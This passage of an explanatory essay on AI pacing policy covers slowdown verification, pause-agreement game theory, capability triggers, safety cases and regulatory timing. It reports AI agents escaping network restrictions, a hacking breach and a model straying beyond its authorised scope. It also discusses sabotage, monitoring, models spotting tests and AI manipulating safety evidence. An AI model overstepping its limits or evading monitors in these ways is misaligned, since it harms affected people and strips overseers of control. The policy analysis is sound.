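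In Gan's scenario, customers lose more than these replies suggest. The version of his policy that works at a productivity of 0.69 gives them no computing power for 30 months, so they would lose the services they already have. Over five years, they would lose 13% of the value they would have received at full speed. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed productivity, another version reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%, though customers would still lose about half of the value over the first two years. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses and make pacing more reliable.

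Gan doesn't combine the lost services with the lower risk, but a rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the size of the danger. If a catastrophe would wipe out all five years of services, a 75% risk at full speed leaves customers with an expected 25% of the full value. Under the policy that leaves an 8% risk and loses 13% of services, they can expect 0.92 × 0.87, or 80%.

If the full-speed risk is only 10% and all the hazards shrink in proportion, the policy reduces that risk to about 0.6%. Customers can then expect 90% at full speed and 86% with the delay. On this narrow measure the delay loses more than it saves, but a permanent catastrophe would also destroy everything after the fifth year. People who care about the long-term future could therefore accept that loss to remove even a small risk, though people with an illness that AI might soon cure have a stronger reason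 to object.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A slowdown needs its own tools for detecting violations, because a company or country that secretly continued capability work could gain an advantage over those that stopped. Rodriguez observes that even if every company wants to slow down, none wants to go first.

For companies, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and inspect its training processes as well as its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. This could address the problem Alan Chan described, that outsiders have only the company's word about how it uses its safeguards.

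Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the companies are not letting the evaluators see everything an employee could, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can discover that a company has broken its promise but can't make it stop, and Mowshowitz doubts that audits and risk reports will have much effect until somebody has the power to act on them.

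Companies' use of computing power is easier to check in some respects, because advanced chips and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide, and inspectors can tell training from serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, a problem already seen in benchmarks that reward both. A rule that reserves 25% of computing power for safety might therefore support a good deal of capability work labelled as safety research. A complete pause on training would be simpler to check, but it would also stop safety research that involves training models.

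The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes how countries might check on each other. In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies train models only in audited clusters, and both countries make their research transparent.

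Much of the technology for verifying a slowdown still needs work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US to speed up development of verification tools that countries could use without trusting each other. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they think the form of pacing they prefer will be impossible later if nobody prepares now. Developing the tools seems sensible even for people who doubt the case for slowing down, because the expense is small compared with the harm of having no way to check an agreement in an emergency.

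### How long verification would work

Verification becomes less useful as a pause goes on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan supposes that two countries freeze their capabilities while their stocks of chips keep growing. The capability gap stays the same, but a country that cheats later has more chips, so it closes the gap faster. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader, while one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

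Gan uses a simple game to work out when an agreement can last. In his example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries go back to racing. When the chance of catching a cheat in time is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*. Cheating is no better than cooperating once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

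Inspectors don't have to be certain of catching a cheat, but they have to work harder when they have less time. If they would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and have *w* months, their chance of catching it is $1 - e^{-mw}$, which is 32% when *mw* is 0.383. If *w* halves, *m* must double to keep the same chance.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will accept a larger reduction than that. Therefore *w* must be at least 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.9 months.

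| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying (at most 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

After 18.9 months, both countries would rather race than bear the burden of the agreement, even though inspectors could still deter cheating.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries must also do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Faster growth in computing power shortens the agreement, to 10.9 months if the stock doubles every three months. This suggests that limiting chip production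 would extend it, though companies would have to accept having fewer chips when the pause ends.

Agreements between near-equals are harder. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. No agreement is then possible at the basic cost of monitoring. Chip controls can therefore support an agreement by giving inspectors more time to detect cheating, although they may also make the other country less willing to sign.

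Gan chose the game's values himself and says no evidence guides them, so 18.9 months is not a prediction. The game also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In his scenario, a follower that cheats and overtakes the frozen leader still loses the race to the final level once the leader restarts, so cheating benefits the follower only if it can use its lead immediately. With the much higher risks from his own model of development, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower would know this.

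The general point about chips is more reliable than the dates. It is also a serious problem for the five-year pause proposed in Plan A. Negotiators would need either monitoring that becomes cheaper or faster as the pause continues, or a limit on the growth of computing power.

### How governments have responded

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up quickly. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

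China did not welcome the proposal either. Beijing described it as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance. Amodei had given China some grounds for this reading, since he wanted to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger.

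Trump feared that a slowdown would make the US lose its lead, while Beijing suspected that it was meant to preserve that lead. A verified agreement that slowed both countries would partly address both objections, but Amodei's chip controls would leave much of China's objection unresolved.

Both governments have since agreed to a smaller measure, a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The White House also signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that, by his account, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. These measures may help people learn of an accident sooner, but neither limits how quickly anyone develops AI.

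## Making decisions when forecasts are unreliable

Forecasts for general AI and similar systems range from 2027 to 2050, and companies and governments have to act before anyone knows which is right. Because of the evidence dilemma, waiting for better forecasts could be the worse choice. They can act without relying on a particular date. Developers can tie precautions to measured abilities, or take on the burden of proving that a system is safe. Governments can make society better able to cope with many kinds of harm, and researchers can divide their work among several assumptions about how hard alignment is. Each approach still depends on a prediction, though usually a more modest one than an arrival date.

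### Commitments triggered by a measured capability

A company can promise to add a safeguard once a model reaches a stated level of ability, whenever that happens. People can agree to this promise even if some expect a dangerous ability in 2027 and others in 2040. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes leading companies' policies of this kind, which also set out when a developer would halt because its safeguards fell short.

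The company still has to predict how long the safeguard will take to build and how fast capability will grow in the meantime. If building takes *L* months and capability doubles every *D* months, work must start when models reach this fraction of the dangerous level:

$$f = 2^{-L/D}$$

The table shows the result for a safeguard that takes a year. The last column is based on a purely illustrative assumption that the danger begins when AI can do a month's work (a time horizon of 167 hours).

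| Capability doubles every | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level | Trigger, as a time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 1/17 | 10 hours |
| Four months | 1/8 | 21 hours |
| 196 days | about 2/7 | 46 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon was reportedly about 40 hours in September 2026, well past two of these triggers. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a month of work around May 2027. A company that started building a safeguard in September 2026, and needed a year to finish it, would be about four months too late.

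Uncertain measurements are a reason to set the trigger even lower. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours but could not rule out 66 hours. If 66 was correct, a company that relied on the estimate would have been almost ten months further along than it thought. A company that tests only finished models can also lose up to four months, because if each model doubles the last one's horizon, one model may fall just below the trigger and the next may reach nearly twice the trigger. A very low trigger could allow for all this, but the company would then pay for safeguards on models that were nowhere near dangerous, and would struggle to convince anyone else that the alarm was justified.

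Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records how long one safety tool took to build. In February 2026 the company set out to automate the search for jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters. The new method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find such jailbreaks. Anthropic finished on 6 October, after 229 days and nearly three months early. If a capability doubles every four months, a company that needs as long to build such a tool would have to start when the capability is at about 27% of the dangerous level. The full lead time was probably longer, because Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind when it set the goal.

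### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with pushing the company to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, which Anthropic switched on in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. But the policy's thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time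 they finished, so the lead-time problem affects evidence as well as safeguards.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone. According to a RAND report it cites, protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Competition played a part too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

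Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The policy also includes commitments for when Anthropic can be confident that other developers are following its safety recommendations for the industry. For cases that none of these commitments cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

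A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company said in November it had met. But OpenAI is so close behind that Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence of a lead, so its promise to delay when ahead may never apply.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. This loss of trust is serious, because companies will hold back for one another only if they trust each other's promises. But a promise that a company would drop under pressure gives false reassurance, and it was better for people to learn this before the highest levels arrived.

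A company that pauses could face enormous financial pressure. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong scenario, describes Anthropic honouring the new promise with a two-month lead. The company loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day, which would total about $120 billion over the two months, and tries the cheapest fixes first.

### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

OpenAI rates models' cyber abilities as "High" or, above that, "Critical". Its 2025 framework defines Critical roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI says it first treated a model as High in February 2026 and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. If OpenAI had started building a safeguard in February that took a year to finish, it would have been ready five months after GPT-6 Astra was named Critical.

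OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and began releasing the model 27 days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. So OpenAI treated crossing its highest threshold as a reason to restrict access to the model rather than withhold it.

OpenAI paused training after incidents. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted frontier work in August and moved resources to safety. The company stopped again in September after another agent got around network restrictions.

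Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, it was still unclear at the end of November whether the September pause had ended.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make its weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. The company says no incident prompted the delay. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*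 (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning. This is mild evidence against the LessWrong scenario, but the company was still selling its existing models and had chosen the timing itself. A six-week delay is also short, so it helps mostly with safeguards that are nearly ready.

These cases show that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. But in most of them, the company acted only after something had gone wrong, and it decided for itself when to resume. Waiting until something goes wrong works only for dangers that first appear on a small scale.

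### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer that needs a safety case must hold back until it can show safety, whereas under a capability trigger it may continue until a test shows danger. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Anthropic's biology tests, the developer may therefore proceed under a trigger but not under a safety case requirement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it.

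A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For example, Anthropic's policy asks developers to argue that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. One could build such a case from the kinds of evidence the policy lists:

1. The model can't carry out serious sabotage without people noticing, as tests of its abilities show.
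2. Restricted access and code review leave it few opportunities.
3. Monitoring would catch an attempt.
4. The model is unlikely to try, judging by evidence about its tendency to deceive or manipulate.

For a weak model, the claim that it lacks dangerous abilities may be enough. As models improve, that claim stops being true, and the safety case has to rely on other claims that are harder to support. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind the risk assessment. The people who write the safety case must then consider that an AI may have manipulated their evidence.

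Testing alone can't provide enough evidence. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week, and it wants the weekly chance of irreversible sabotage to be under 1%. The chance per task must then be below one in 100 million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled real work and the model didn't recognise them as tests.

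The main objection to safety cases is that nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough. Anthropic concedes much of this in the same policy, saying it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will make the model safe. It adds that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The company would like outside bodies to judge the arguments, but for now its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for it. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the policy doesn't let them stop a release.

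The UK began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can fail. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that expects to release its model could easily make the same assumption and treat its own safety case as paperwork.

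On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor what a model does.

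OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to help set the thresholds. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, so its perplexity is about 7, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Developers can forecast perplexity fairly easily, as they can the loss, but they can't use it to predict which dangerous skills a model will have.

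Webtekno reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from written reasoning. The data he shared came from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The company also didn't propose anyone to enforce the limits.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests cast doubt on the specific claim that the model would stay within its authorised scope. This is the nearest thing to a failed safety case in 2026, and it suggests that a safety case can affect a decision when its claim is narrow enough to test.

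### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, want governments to focus on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that governments that can't tell which harms AI will bring should prefer measures that help in many possible futures. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few companies because they think the restriction would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure.

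A hospital that can restore its records within a day is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a group of AI agents. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences without forecasting when general AI will arrive.

The Hugging Face hack offers some support for this. OpenAI's technical report shows that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's defences didn't stop the break-in, but people learned of it without relying on OpenAI to notice.

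Resilience can also take a long time to build. Altman said in July that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden" against new levels of capability, Axios reports. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would double 21 times in seven years. The process for drugs can be much faster in an emergency, as with the first Covid vaccines, which took less than a year. But a country can't count on having a year, and thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies would have to prepare, not just a few AI developers.

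Resilience does not help against a disaster that nobody survives. If it halved the damage from every ordinary AI accident but did not change a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the chance of extinction over 30 years would still be 26%.

Advocates of resilience can answer that it also makes the worst disasters less likely, because many would begin as smaller ones. If people secured their computers better, a swarm could hijack fewer of them for the kind of botnet Amodei fears. This argument is good when an AI has to seize resources from unwilling owners, but weak when people have already trusted the AI with them. Resilience seems worthwhile on any forecast, but people who take the risk of extinction seriously need more than resilience.

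### Research for easy and hard versions of the problem

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the premise that even near-term AI systems are hard to predict. Making advanced AI safe could turn out to be very easy, impossible or anything in between, so the company plans for three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely enough | Work on problems such as misuse and the effects of automation |
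| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safer ways to train AI and share them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that others stop |

Anthropic expects its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, because things would probably go well anyway in the optimistic one and no technique would work in the pessimistic one. It therefore wants better ways to make AI systems safe and to measure how safe they are. If the safety techniques keep failing, the measurements could help persuade people not to build those systems.

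This plan requires someone to work out which scenario is true before it is too late. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. To see how much trouble this causes, suppose a researcher initially gives the optimistic scenario a 30% chance, the intermediate 50% and the pessimistic 20%. Suppose also that today's models would have a 90% chance of behaving well in either extreme scenario, but only a 50% chance in the intermediate one.

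If the models then behave well, Bayes' rule gives 39% for the optimistic scenario, 36% for the intermediate one and 26% for the pessimistic one. The pessimistic scenario has become more likely, up from 20%, because good behavior is evidence against only the intermediate one. If the models misbehave, the chances become 10%, 83% and 7%.

On those assumptions, the break-ins of 2026 were a hopeful sign, since they suggest a problem that people can see and work on. Someone who expects weak systems to misbehave openly even in the pessimistic scenario would be less hopeful. Researchers would have to settle that disagreement before they could learn much from a model's behaviour.

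Anthropic also argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and that a company like itself should therefore build them. Building them helps in the intermediate scenario but could make the pessimistic one worse. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

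By November, the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving over 100 more from the teams that build its models. Such a large shift so late suggests that too few people had been working on safety. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That is the right response to the pessimistic scenario, but it depends on the company recognising it in time.

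### Acting too early or too late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei worried that the first serious government measures were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. If capability doubles every four months, rules a year behind suit systems an eighth as capable as current ones.

He still defends having waited. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might misbehave on its own, but not what form those risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that later laws could be based on better evidence.

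One can put his reasoning as a comparison of costs. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, the harm would cost *H* and has probability *p*, and the precaution has a chance *e* of preventing it. Acting is worthwhile if

$$p\,e\,H > C$$

Suppose a law costs 1 unit and is meant to prevent a loss of 100 units that has a 10% chance of happening. If people understand the danger so poorly that the law has only a 5% chance of preventing it, the law saves 0.5 units on average, which is less than it costs. If they learn enough to raise that chance to 50%, it saves 5. So waiting can be reasonable even when the danger is real, provided that people learn something useful and can still act afterwards.

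That second condition is the weak point. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. If legislators wait until the danger is clear, the law may come after the harm. It might be better to create an agency early and let it choose the tests later, since people often know they will need an inspector before they know exactly what to inspect.

By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thought AI might soon need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials, but didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

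Five months later, Amodei asked for a waiting period before companies could use a much stronger model to build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could grow longer over time. His June plan had focused on releases, but the incidents OpenAI disclosed the following month happened during internal tests, so even a well-informed advocate of regulation was designing rules for a problem that had already changed.

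Acting early can do harm, such as delaying medicines or losing people's trust when an alarm proves false. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. But the delay did little lasting damage, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

Early action is easiest to justify when people can easily undo it and the harm it is meant to prevent would be permanent. Incident reporting, outside testing and short delays mostly meet that standard. A pause of many years is harder to defend by that standard, because some people would die waiting for treatments it delayed. Its supporters therefore need more confidence that the danger is real and that the extra time would reduce it.
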